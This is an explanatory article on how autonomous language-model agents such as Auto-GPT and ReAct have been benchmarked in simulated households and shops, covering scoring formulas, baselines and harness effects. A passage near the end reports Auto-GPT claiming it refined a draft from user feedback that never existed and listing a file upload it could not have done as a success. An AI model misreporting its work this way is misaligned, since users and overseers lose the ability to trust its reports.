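# Benchmarks for autonomous language-model agents in online decision making

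## What an autonomous agent is and what it means to test its decisions

An autonomous language-model agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, with a large language model choosing each step. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the *scaffold*, builds the model's prompts, carries out the actions the model writes and records the results. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for its user after each answer, an agent keeps acting until it finishes the task, fails or reaches a limit. A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks in a controlled environment, such as a copy of a shopping website, with a rule for scoring what the agent did.

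Auto-GPT made the idea widely known. Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the software company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023 (Belcic, *What is AutoGPT?*). It connected OpenAI's model GPT-4 to web search, files and other tools, and by the time Grootendorst wrote *Decoding Auto-GPT*, more than 140,000 people had starred it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The stars showed interest in the program, but it was unclear how often it finished what it started. In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He tested agents of this type in a simulated shop and a simulated household (*Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, 2023).

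### One turn of the loop

Auto-GPT works in a cycle, most of which is visible in its prompt. In a thread on OpenAI's forum called *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a developer posting as stevenic reverse engineered that prompt and ran it by hand through GPT-4. The prompt opens with a role and a goal, in this case to write a short story about flowers. It then lists constraints (a short-term memory of 4,000 words, no help from the user), twenty commands ranging from a web search to sending a tweet, and resources, followed by an instruction to review and criticise past actions. The last part requires the reply to be in JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read. One group of fields holds the model's thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism, and another holds a single command with its arguments.

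Yang and colleagues printed several real turns. In one, the goal was to buy a pink two-pack of hair towel wraps of a given brand for less than $20. The agent had just run a search, so its observation was the first page of results, with ten products. GPT-4 wrote that it had found a match, reasoning that the first item fitted the description and cost $4.99. It planned to click on the item, review the details and buy. Under "criticism" it rejected a smaller model's suggestion to go back to the search page. Its command was to click on the product's code.

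The scaffold then takes over, as the source code of one version of Auto-GPT shows. This version is part of LangChain, an open-source library for building programs on language models. The program extracts the command from the reply, looks for a tool of that name and runs it. If the arguments are wrong or the tool crashes, the program writes an error message in place of the result so the model can correct itself on the next turn. The program then saves the reply and the result to memory, adds the result to the conversation, and asks the model again which command to use next. A special "finish" command ends the run. The code counts its turns but never checks the count against a limit, so little else ends the run unless a human is watching.

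The agent's memory needs a system for storing and retrieving text because a model can take in only a limited amount at once. In Grootendorst's account of the original program, the scaffold turns each prompt and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that lies close to the lists for texts of similar meaning, and stores it in a database. Before the next turn, the scaffold looks up earlier steps and has GPT-4 summarise them for the new prompt. The model does not change between turns, so it has access to earlier steps only to the extent that the scaffold includes them in the prompt.

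Yang and colleagues define an "Auto-GPT styled" agent by five properties:

1. It gets high-level goals and instructions at the start of a complex task, and no step-by-step guidance from a human afterwards.
2. It writes a monologue before every action, under the headings thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism.
3. It can use a variety of tools after reading simple instructions and a few examples.
4. It has a long-term memory and a way of retrieving things from it.
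5. Moving it to a new kind of task takes little work beyond stating the goal and describing the tools.

An agent can have all five of these design properties and still fail every task, and it is not obvious that each one helps. Stevenic found that removing the reasoning field caused problems, but doubted that the criticism field was needed and, after walking through one whole task, had seen no use for a memory of past episodes. The prompt also had a bug that put each of the model's replies into the next prompt twice. This is one developer's experience over a night or so, with no measurements, but it points to a real difficulty, because a score for the whole agent does not show which parts of its design contributed to it.

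### Decisions made online

Yang and colleagues describe online decision-making tasks as ones that "involve responding to unknown external environments". They contrast these with offline reasoning tasks, which a solver can plan ahead. An arithmetic word problem is offline because the question contains everything needed, so a solver can work out and check the whole solution before answering.

The household tasks are different because the agent can't plan every action in advance. In one of them, it must examine a mug with a desk lamp in a room with two desks, six shelves, six drawers, a bed and a safe, without being told where the mug is. In the turn Yang and colleagues printed, the agent (running on GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model) had gone to shelf 2 and found a credit card and a pen. It reasoned that mugs tend to be on shelves and desks or in drawers, and went on to shelf 3. A plan made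 at the start could have included searching the furniture, but not taking the mug from desk 1. The agent acts partly to find out what to do next, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Yang and colleagues noted that most techniques for improving language models' reasoning had concentrated on problems that allow planning in advance. Success on those problems was therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on a task like finding the mug.

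"Online" here comes from *online algorithms*, which have to make decisions before all of their input has arrived (Hartline, 2026). It does not refer to the internet, even though one of the two environments is a website. Hartline's *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* reviews a branch of learning theory where the term has a stricter meaning. There, a learner faces the same set of choices over many rounds, in an environment that may be hostile, and must do nearly as well as the best single action picked in hindsight. The shortfall is called *regret*. *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2006) uses the phrase "online decision making" for this problem and gives the example of a gambler who repeatedly chooses among the arms of a slot machine.

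Unlike the learning theorist, Yang and colleagues do not require an agent to improve. An agent that shops equally well on its first and five-hundredth tasks has learned nothing in between, but its average score may be excellent. The shop is harder in another respect, because a click determines which page comes next and therefore which choices remain, whereas an action in the classical model that Hartline presents affects only the payoff of the current round.

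### A shopper who sees one page at a time

The standard way to write down such a problem is as a *partially observable Markov decision process*. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state of the environment and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only an observation of the state, not the full state. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines its simulated shop, which Yang and colleagues later used, as a process with six parts, (S, A, T, R, U, O).

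| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| S | states | the current web page: search, results, item or item details |
| A | actions | typing a query on the search page; choosing a button on any other page |
| T: S × A → S | transitions | the page that follows each action |
| R: S × A → [0, 1] | reward | a number between 0 and 1, paid at the purchase |
| U | instructions | the customer's request in ordinary English |
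| O | observations | the text of the page together with the request |

In general, transitions can involve chance, but Yao and colleagues made theirs deterministic, so the same query always returns the same results. The problem is hard because each page shows so little. The shop has about 1.18 million products, and a results page lists only a handful. Each product also has attributes, such as "waterproof", that are available to the scoring program but hidden from the agent, which has to infer them from titles and descriptions.

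Under these conditions the current page is often not enough to choose well. A shopper on the third product needs to remember the price of the first. The agent's rule for choosing, its *policy*, therefore takes in the whole history:

π(aₜ | u, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

The agent's policy gives the probability of taking action aₜ at step t, given the request u and everything observed and done so far. In Auto-GPT, the language model supplies the policy, but the scaffold determines how much of the history the model receives. A bad choice may therefore come from the model or from a scaffold that left the relevant page out of the model's input.

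This scheme also applies outside shopping. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same six parts for eight environments, including a computer's command line, a database and a card game.

### Episodes, scores and baselines

An *episode* is one attempt at one task. In the shop, it starts at the search page and normally ends when the agent presses "Buy". Liu and colleagues distinguish four other endings: the history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the reply breaks the required format, the reply is well formed but names an impossible action, or the agent uses up its turns or keeps repeating itself. The first two have little to do with judgement about shopping, but a success rate alone does not distinguish them from buying the wrong product.

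The *step limit* is the largest number of actions an agent can take in an episode. The tester sets it, and it affects the result because an agent with more steps can recover from more mistakes. Yang and colleagues allowed Auto-GPT 20 steps in the shop and 35 in the household. They allowed 100 and 50 for the smaller comparison models, which had learned by copying recorded expert actions.

The *success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent met every requirement of the task. Many environments also give a *partial reward*. Yao and colleagues use the example of a customer who wants waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars. This request has four requirements: two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit. For a product of the right type, the reward is the number of requirements met divided by the total. Choosing waterproof, soft-soled sneakers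 at 80 dollars but in red earns 3/4. If the product is of the wrong type, a further factor lowers the reward. The *task score* is 100 times the average reward. An agent that always got only the colour wrong on requests like this one would have a task score of 75 and a success rate of zero.

Real results show the same gap. Yao and colleagues included a simple rule as a *baseline*, a reference point that any serious method should beat. The rule pastes the customer's request into the search box and buys the first result, without choosing any options. It got a task score of 45.6 and a success rate of 9.6%. A task score of 50 out of 100 is therefore less impressive than it might look, because a program that makes no decisions can get most of it.

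*Held-out* tasks are those the developers did not use for training. Yao and colleagues randomly divided 12,087 requests into 10,587 for training, 1,000 for adjusting the models and 500 for the final test. Since all of them come from the same pool, the test measures how well an agent handles new requests of a familiar kind, not how well it would handle an unfamiliar shop. Language models also train on enormous amounts of web text, which may include benchmarks that people have posted online. Liu and colleagues published the answers and checking scripts for 269 development tasks but did not release the 1,091 test tasks.

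A test of an agent should check the result of its actions rather than rely on its report that it has finished. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked, and the test should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. The same agent may also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, since a model's output varies between runs. If it succeeds 75% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Whether 75% is good enough depends on whether the user needs the agent to succeed once or every time.

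### What the score belongs to

It is natural to read a result as a fact about the model, as in "GPT-4 scores 24%". But the model never meets the task alone. The scaffold determines what it sees and remembers, and the *test harness*, the program that runs the agent through the tasks and marks the outcome, determines what counts as success. (Usage varies: Anthropic calls the scaffold an "agent harness", and many writers call either program simply "the harness".)

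Grading errors can greatly distort an agent's score. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce published research results. One of the company's researchers then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved too much randomness to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after the bugs were fixed and it was given a less restrictive scaffold. Both changes were made at once, so their separate effects can't be determined from these scores.

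ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing, offers a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official program discarded the private reasoning of its model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out the rules again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

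OpenAI sells the interface that provides these settings, so it has a reason to recommend them. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found the same effect with a later model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard program and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning. The gap was wider at low effort, where the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

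The higher score is not necessarily the true one, because the two programs measure different things. ARC Prize defends its standard program as a fair comparison between companies, since every model gets the same minimal interface and must decide for itself what to write down. The other program measures how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, but the labels are easily lost when people quote the scores. GPT-6 Astra's best score on the benchmark is 99.9%, and the score OpenAI gives for GPT-5.6 Sol before its changes is 7.8%. Comparing those scores credits the newer model with an improvement that comes partly from the scaffold. With the standard program for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

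## 2020 to 2022: a simulated household and a simulated shop

Yang and colleagues tested Auto-GPT on two existing benchmarks, the simulated household ALFWorld (2020) and the simulated shop WebShop (2022). The benchmarks' designers intended them for small models trained for one environment, whereas Auto-GPT relies on a general model that receives only a goal and a description of its tools. The scores from those years are now out of date. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reports success rates of 96.1% in ALFWorld and 82.6% in WebShop for a model with 7 billion parameters trained in these environments. But the older scores were the baselines for the first agents that worked by prompting alone, and how researchers obtained those scores affects what a comparison with them can show.

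### ALFWorld: housework as a text game

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combined two earlier systems. ALFRED is a set of household tasks in a 3D simulator, where the agent sees images as a robot would and moves by small steps such as "move ahead" and "rotate left". TextWorld is an engine for text games, where the player types commands and reads what happens. Shridhar and colleagues built a text game to match each ALFRED scene. They expected an agent to learn the logic of housework, such as washing an apple before putting it in the fridge, faster in text and then apply it in the 3D simulator. Training in text was about seven times faster. The language-model agents described below, and later Auto-GPT, played only the text games.

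The program stores each scene as a list of facts. In one example, the player is at the microwave, the mug is in the microwave, and the microwave is closed but can be opened. The command "open microwave" replaces the fact "closed" with the fact "open". Scoring is simple because the program can check whether the facts that define the goal are true.

There are six types of task and 120 rooms, divided equally among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Shridhar and colleagues left out the ALFRED tasks that involve slicing things or carrying them in a bowl.

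| Task type | Example | Training tasks | Test tasks, seen rooms | Test tasks, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean and place | clean the knife and put it in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | heat a mug and put it on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
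| Cool and place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

The 140 "seen" tasks take place in rooms from training, but with different numbers of objects in different places. The 134 "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms with different furniture and layouts, so an agent cannot solve them by remembering a particular kitchen. Both sets use the same six task types, commands and standard goal phrasing as training.

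Consider the task of heating a mug and putting it on the coffee table. The game opens with a numbered list of the furniture and appliances in the room, but the list does not mention any mug. Shridhar and colleagues wrote a scripted expert for their training games, which breaks a task of this type into six subgoals:

1. Find a mug. The agent might start with "go to cabinet 1". If the cabinet is closed, it needs a second command, "open cabinet 1", to see what is inside.
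2. Pick it up, with "take mug 1 from cabinet 1".
3. Find the microwave, with "go to microwave 1".
4. Heat the mug, with "heat mug 1 with microwave 1". This one command stands for several movements of the robot.
5. Find the coffee table.
6. Put the mug on it. The game then prints "You won!"

Most of the difficulty is in the first subgoal, finding the object, and in keeping track of the rest. A kitchen may have a dozen cabinets, and an agent that forgets which ones it has opened will run out of steps. If a command fails because the agent is in the wrong place or has named an object that is not there, the game prints only "Nothing happens". An agent that heats the mug but leaves it on the counter gets the same failing score as one that never finds it.

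### BUTLER, trained by copying an expert

Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent called BUTLER for these games. It has a vision module and a motion controller for the 3D house, but the text games use only its "brain". This is a small neural network that takes the goal, the opening description and a few recent observations as input and generates the next command word by word. It started with word representations from an existing language model and learned everything else from the household games.

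Shridhar and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, in which the agent experiments with actions and receives a reward when it completes a task. This failed because the agent almost never produced a valid command by chance. They put the probability of doing so with a sequence of ten words or word pieces at about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The agent could not learn without rewards, so they turned to imitation learning and trained it to copy the scripted expert.

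The simplest form of imitation is to record the expert's games and train the network to predict the expert's next command. Its weakness is that the expert never gets lost. Once the learner has made a mistake, it is in a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make another. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") deals with this by collecting the expert's advice in the situations that the learner itself gets into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011 and justified it with the no-regret theory that Hartline reviews. In ALFWorld it works as follows:

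1. The learner plays training games with the expert's help. At first the expert provides all the actions, and over 50,000 episodes its share falls steadily to 1%.
2. At every step, the expert supplies the command it would give in the current situation.
3. The program adds the situation and the expert's command to a growing collection of examples.
4. After every five steps of play, the network trains on a random sample from the collection.

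The collection therefore comes to include the learner's own mistakes, each paired with a sensible way to continue.

When a command fails, BUTLER switches to *beam search*, which builds up several probable commands at once instead of one. It keeps the five best and tries them in order until one works. BUTLER does this because a network that always writes its most probable command tends to repeat the one that failed, since the reply "Nothing happens" contains no useful information.

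Shridhar and colleagues measured how much these two features contributed by removing them one at a time. A network that only copied recorded games succeeded on 10% of tasks in seen rooms and 9% in unseen rooms. Adding DAgger raised these figures to 19% and 22%, and adding beam search as well raised them to 40% and 37%. About half of BUTLER's score in seen rooms therefore came from beam search, a retry rule that involves no learning and would be called part of the scaffold in later agents.

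The main results table gives 40% for seen rooms and 35% for unseen ones. The 37% that later work quotes comes from a second table, for which Shridhar and colleagues used a different rule to choose among their training runs. These scores are all for a single agent trained on all six task types. Agents trained on one type each scored from 22% (examining things under a lamp) to 100% (cooling things) in unseen rooms. When the all-task agent moved to the 3D house, where it also had to recognise objects and avoid collisions, its success rate fell to 19% in seen rooms and 10% in unseen ones.

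A language model soon solved most of ALFWorld's tasks. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) took the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, and trained it on one recorded expert game for each of the 3,553 training tasks. It succeeded on 91% of tasks in seen rooms and 95% in unseen rooms. It learned only by copying the expert's actions, without DAgger or a retry rule. The earlier network had reached about 10% that way. GPT-2 was much larger than that network and could take in more of the game's history. It had also already been trained on a large amount of English text, and Micheli and Fleuret considered this prior knowledge of language decisive.

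Training on only 42 recorded games gave scores of 47% and 40%. These rose to 69% and 60% after the model practised and was trained further on its own successful attempts. The fully trained model had only seen goals phrased like "put a hot apple in fridge", and it did worse when human annotators wrote the goals in their own words, managing 42% in seen rooms and 57% in unseen ones. So by April 2021 a small trained model could solve nearly all of the standard version of the test, but it was still unclear whether a model could do the household tasks without being trained on them.

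Scores from different years may also refer to somewhat different tasks. BUTLER and GPT-2 had to write each command from scratch. In the version that *G-Skill* (2026) describes, the agent receives, at every turn, a list of the commands the game will accept. Shridhar and colleagues had tried such lists with BUTLER but abandoned them because the agents quickly overfitted without learning the preconditions of actions, and failed every task in the 3D house.

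### WebShop: a shop made from Amazon's pages

ALFWorld's text comes from templates with a small vocabulary. Yao and colleagues designed WebShop to combine the untidy language of real websites with automatic scoring. The shop's 1.18 million products come from amazon.com and cover fashion, make-up, electronics, furniture and food.

The 12,087 requests came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a product with its category, attributes and buying options, and wrote an instruction for an imaginary shopping assistant. Workers were asked to describe the product faithfully without copying its title. Each request also has a price limit above the product's price, so at least one product in the shop fits each request, although the agent may not be able to find it.

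The agent enters a query on the search page and gets results, ten to a page. Opening a product brings up its item page, which has the price, the options (such as size and colour) and the "Buy" button. A further click opens an item-detail page with a longer description. The agent can go back and search again at any point before buying.

The search engine is a fixed program that ranks products by how well their words match those in the query and returns at most 50. When Yao and colleagues used the full text of a request as the query, the product the request was based on appeared on the first page about a third of the time. More than half the time, it was not in the results.

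The attributes hidden from the agent are short phrases such as "soft sole". Yao and colleagues used a program to extract frequent two-word phrases from the product texts, then removed the meaningless ones by hand, leaving 670 attributes.

### How WebShop scores a purchase

The reward for a purchase is the share of the customer's requirements that it meets, multiplied by a factor for the type of product. In full, the formula is:

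r = r_type × ( |U_att ∩ Y_att| + |U_opt ∩ Y_opt| + 1[y_price ≤ u_price] ) / ( |U_att| + |U_opt| + 1 )

U stands for the request and Y for the purchase, so |U_att ∩ Y_att| is the number of requested attributes that the product has. The second term counts the options in the same way. The third term is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise.

In the request for black-and-blue sneakers under 90 dollars, the customer actually asked for "puffy soles", which the scoring program represents as the attribute "soft sole". If the agent buys a pair that lacks this attribute but meets the other three requirements, then

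r = 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1) = 3/4.

For the success rate, this purchase is a failure.

The factor r_type is included because different kinds of products can share attributes. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be cruelty-free, free of genetically modified ingredients and sold in packs of two. The factor is 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well the nouns in the product titles match and whether the categories agree. A factor of 0.5 would reduce the 3/4 above to 3/8.

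An agent can earn the full reward with a different product from the one the request was based on, which is reasonable, since many red shirts satisfy a customer who wants a red shirt. The reward also gives every requirement the same weight, which is less reasonable. Going over budget lowers the reward no more than choosing the wrong colour, although many customers would not consider the two mistakes equally bad.

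The program also looks for exact matches and misses synonyms. Yao and colleagues re-scored 200 human purchases by hand, accepting, for example, "easy carry" where the request called for something lightweight. The task score rose from 74.9 to 76.3 for average workers and from 81.5 to 89.9 for the best workers, and no purchase scored lower by hand than by program. WebShop's scores are therefore somewhat too low, especially for good shoppers.

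### Rules, trained models and people in the shop

Yao and colleagues compared the fixed rule described earlier (search for the full request, buy the first result) with two trained agents and with people. In each trained agent, one language model writes the search queries and another chooses which button to press. The first agent learned by imitation from 1,012 human shopping sessions. The second started from the first and was trained further with reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues also tested all three programs on the real Amazon and eBay websites, without further training, using 100 of the test requests.

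| Shopper | WebShop task score | WebShop success rate | Amazon success rate | eBay success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
| Human workers, average | 75.5 | 50.0% | 65% | 40% |
| Human workers, "experts" | 82.1 | 59.6% | – | – |

Reinforcement learning raised the task score but not the success rate. After training, the agent averaged fewer than five steps per purchase, down from 9.4, and looked at fewer products. It got better at matching attributes, product type and price but worse at choosing options. It was trained on a reward that gives partial credit, so a quick purchase that met most of the requirements was often good enough.

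Choosing a product limited the trained agents much more than searching did. Yao and colleagues gave a program access to the hidden attributes and the reward, and had it try every product in the search results with every combination of options. It succeeded 85.4% of the time using the unedited request as its query, and 87.8% using the experts' final queries. The results therefore usually included a suitable product, even though the original one was often missing. The trained agents either did not recognise the suitable product or did not select the right options.

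One request was for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high. A human shopper looked at one product, went back, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades" because product pages tend to abbreviate measurements. The shopper then selected the size and colour and earned the full reward. The agent trained with reinforcement learning searched once, opened one product, bought it without choosing any options, and received a reward of 0.2.

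The human success rate of 59.6% comes from five crowd workers and is not a limit on what people can do. The workers were called "experts" because they had done well in a qualification test, and they were paid 70 cents per purchase. Their individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. Yao and colleagues attributed many of the failures to impatience, with workers buying the first plausible product they opened. Since exact matching also lowered good shoppers' scores, a careful and motivated person would probably score well above 59.6%.

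The agents could not buy anything on Amazon or eBay, because the program that connected them to the websites never passed on the final click on "Buy". The researchers scored the chosen products by hand. The trained agents did almost as well on Amazon as in the simulated shop, which suggests that they had learned something about shopping in general. But the fixed rule's success rate doubled on Amazon, probably because Amazon's search engine is better than WebShop's. The imitation agent's lead over the rule on Amazon, 27% against 19%, could be due to chance, because with 100 requests each rate has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The difference on eBay, 21% against 7%, is clearer.

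### ReAct: prompting in place of training

All the trained agents described so far needed at least dozens of demonstrations from their environment, and most needed thousands of games or more. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) showed that a large general model could do comparably well with one or two examples in its prompt. It used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without further training. The prompt contained worked examples followed by the new task, and the model continued the text. Shunyu Yao, the first author, had also led the work on WebShop.

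The name ReAct combines "reasoning" and "acting". If A is the set of actions that the environment accepts and L is the set of all possible pieces of text, the agent chooses at each step from the larger set

Â = A ∪ L.

An action from A changes the environment and brings back an observation. Yao, Zhao and colleagues call a piece of text from L a *thought*. It doesn't change the environment, but the program adds it to the history that the model reads before its next step, so it can influence the agent's later choices. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the model decides when to write a thought. Auto-GPT, which came out five months later, required the model to write a set of thoughts before every command.

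One of the printed games shows how the thoughts help the agent. The task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The agent first wrote down the order of the subgoals and a list of places where a knife was likely to be. It searched the cabinets and drawers, found a knife on the second countertop, noted that it now had to go to the sink, and finished the task. The researchers also ran the model with the thoughts removed from the same examples, a version they call Act. It found the knife sooner but tried to clean it without going to the sink. The game printed "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same few commands until the end.

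For the full test, Yao, Zhao and colleagues wrote thoughts into three example games for each ALFWorld task type. Each prompt contained two of the three games, and varying the choice and order gave six prompts per type. They ran all six on the 134 tasks in unseen rooms. The best run succeeded on 71% of the tasks, the average was 57% and the worst was 48%. Without thoughts, the best of the six runs succeeded on 45%. The runs with thoughts did better in all six paired comparisons.

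Longer prompts alone do not explain the difference. In another version, the thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal, and could not note that a subgoal was complete or suggest where an object might be. The best run of this version reached 53%. The useful thoughts were apparently those that tracked progress and drew on general knowledge of households.

| Agent | What it learned from | Success rate, unseen rooms |
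|---|---|---|
| Plain copying (Shridhar and colleagues) | recorded expert games | 9% |
| BUTLER, all task types | 100,000 training episodes with an expert | 37% |
| GPT-2 (Micheli and Fleuret) | 3,553 recorded expert games | 95% |
| Act with PaLM, best of six runs | two examples per prompt | 45% |
| ReAct with PaLM, average of six runs | two examples per prompt | 57% |
| ReAct with PaLM, best of six runs | two examples per prompt | 71% |

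The abstract of *ReAct* overstates the method's advantage over earlier ones, giving it as 34 percentage points (71% against BUTLER's 37%). The 71% is the best of six runs, chosen by their scores on the test tasks, and someone with a single prompt should expect something closer to the average of 57%. ReAct also had a separate prompt for each task type, so its prompt always included two solved examples of the kind of task it was facing, while the 37% belongs to one BUTLER agent that handled all six types. Shridhar and colleagues had also trained specialised agents, whose overall success rate, weighted by the number of test tasks of each type, is about 52%. Compared with these specialists, ReAct's advantage is 19 points for its best run and about 5 for its average.

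*ReAct* leaves GPT-2's 95% out of its comparison. Yao, Zhao and colleagues explain in a footnote that Micheli and Fleuret had trained one model on all task types, but that is equally true of the BUTLER agent with 37%, which they included. ReAct was therefore not the most successful agent on ALFWorld in 2022. Its achievement was to do as well as it did with two examples per prompt, when the alternatives needed thousands of games.

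On WebShop, with one worked example in the prompt and no thoughts, PaLM succeeded on 30.1% of the 500 test requests, about the same rate as the agent trained on 1,012 human sessions. With ReAct, which adds thoughts, it succeeded on 40.0%, and its task score rose from 62.3 to 66.6. A ten-point difference on 500 requests is unlikely to be due to chance. The thoughts helped the agent connect a vague request with the wording on a product page, for instance by noting that an ottoman of a certain size would suit someone who wanted a space-saving bench. ReAct's success rate was still almost 20 points below that of human experts, who looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

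Nobody can now repeat these experiments exactly. Google never released PaLM-540B to the public. Yao, Zhao and colleagues also ran their best ALFWorld prompts on a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which succeeded on 78.4% of the tasks, but OpenAI shut that version down in January 2024. Dutta and Hsiao's *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) instead tested ReAct's prompts on eight smaller open models, for twelve hours each. The method's success clearly depended on the model. Google's gemma-2-9b-it solved 37 of the 59 tasks it got through, or 62%, while Llama-2-7b solved 4 of 50.

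Dutta and Hsiao describe failures that would become familiar in later agents. Some models kept trying to take an object from a place where it wasn't, until they reached the limit of 50 steps. One picked up a hand towel when the task called for a cloth, then tried to clean it and put it away. In a further test with 14 tasks, the agents completed two correctly but the game didn't register it, so both would have counted as failures in the success rate. Dutta and Hsiao excluded them from their results.

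## Spring 2023: why Auto-GPT had no standard benchmark

By the time Auto-GPT came out on 30 March 2023, ReAct had shown that a prompted model could shop and do housework in a simulator. Suitable tests therefore existed, but in June Yang and colleagues still gave two reasons for doubt about how well Auto-GPT worked: its limited ability to act in the real world and the "absence of benchmarks". Its developers did not know how well it worked either, and their introduction to the program, *Auto GPT*, warned that it might do badly in complex business settings and asked users to share their results if it did well.

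People mostly shared anecdotes about Auto-GPT, and there were many because it soon became the top trending project on GitHub. Digital Trends described an agent whose user had told it to build and run an online business and increase its net worth. Joshua Browder, the head of DoNotPay, whose app handles consumer disputes, said that Auto-GPT had negotiated a $100 credit and a 20% discount in a live chat with the cable company Comcast. In New Atlas' *The insane promise*, the reporter suspected that DoNotPay's app had done most of the work.

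The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for real accomplishments by Auto-GPT that spring and found almost none, apart from some reports that it was useful for market research (*On AutoGPT*). It tended to stray from its task, get stuck in loops and leave things unfinished. Mowshowitz expected the loops to be easy to fix. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn’t Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, also reported that it often ran for long periods without producing anything.

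Avram Piltch ran into Auto-GPT's limits when he tried it for Tom's Hardware in April. While writing a Windows tutorial, it generated a plan to test the draft on a sample of users, although it had no way of reaching any. About ten seconds later it reported that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received", but the text had barely changed. In another session it generated a plan to upload a website without having the login details for a server, and afterwards listed the file transfer among its successes.

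### Goals with no checkable end

Piltch's most successful session shows why such work is hard to score. The goal was a three-page website for a fictional web-design company, saved as HTML files. Piltch added "stop" as a separate goal to make sure the program would end. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, the agent had produced the three files. On the home page, it praised a "team of experienced developers" that it had made up. The privacy policy said that the company might collect personal information, although Piltch had specified that it did not.

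A program can easily check that three files exist and, with more effort, that the privacy policy follows the instructions. But whether the home page is good depends on what the client wanted, and Piltch admitted providing too little information for a good one. A human contractor would have asked questions, but Auto-GPT could not.

Vague goals were an obstacle in principle to a standard benchmark. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* repeats one goal people suggested for Auto-GPT, "help me grow my flower business". To score that, a tester must first decide what counts as growth, over what period, and how the business would have done without the agent. These decisions narrow the task, so it no longer tests whether the agent can make sense of a vague request, which was much of Auto-GPT's appeal.

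Some ambitious goals can be measured numerically. Mowshowitz quotes Amjad Masad, head of the programming company Replit, who proposed making money as the ultimate test for such an agent. Profit is easy to count, but it may take months to appear and depends partly on luck. Two agents also could not face the same market under the same conditions, so a comparison between them would be weak unless each ran many businesses.

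### Obstacles that engineering could remove

The other obstacles were practical, although removing them sometimes changed what a test measured.

Auto-GPT had no standard benchmark partly because the name did not refer to a fixed system. The model, tools and code all varied, and many users ran it on GPT-3.5 because they had no access to GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought the version available at the time was "much worse than what will exist in two weeks". A tester can hold every part constant and record the versions, but the score may soon be out of date.

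Runs were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) of input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. A step that sent 4,000 tokens and got back 500 cost about 15 cents. At 20 steps per purchase, running WebShop's 500 test requests once would have cost $1,500. Yang and colleagues used only the first 50 requests, mainly because of GPT-4's cost.

One pass may not be enough, since results vary between runs. In a September 2023 GitHub note on performance, an Auto-GPT developer recommended reporting the average success rate over several tries. The developer added that changing one word of a prompt can have unpredictable effects, and suggested that an agent with a success rate between 30% and 80% on a task could probably exceed 95% after minor changes to the prompt. If that is right, a middling score depends as much on how long someone has worked on the prompt as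 on the agent.

Another problem is that website owners can change their sites at any time. One check in Auto-GPT's own benchmark asked for the price of a book on a public practice site and expected £25.89. If the site's owner changed the price, an agent that read the page correctly would fail. The remedy is to test agents on a private copy, as WebShop does. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks described in *OpenHands* (2024), does the same for several kinds of website, including forums and shops. Using a copy makes runs comparable but doesn't test whether agents can cope with pages that change.

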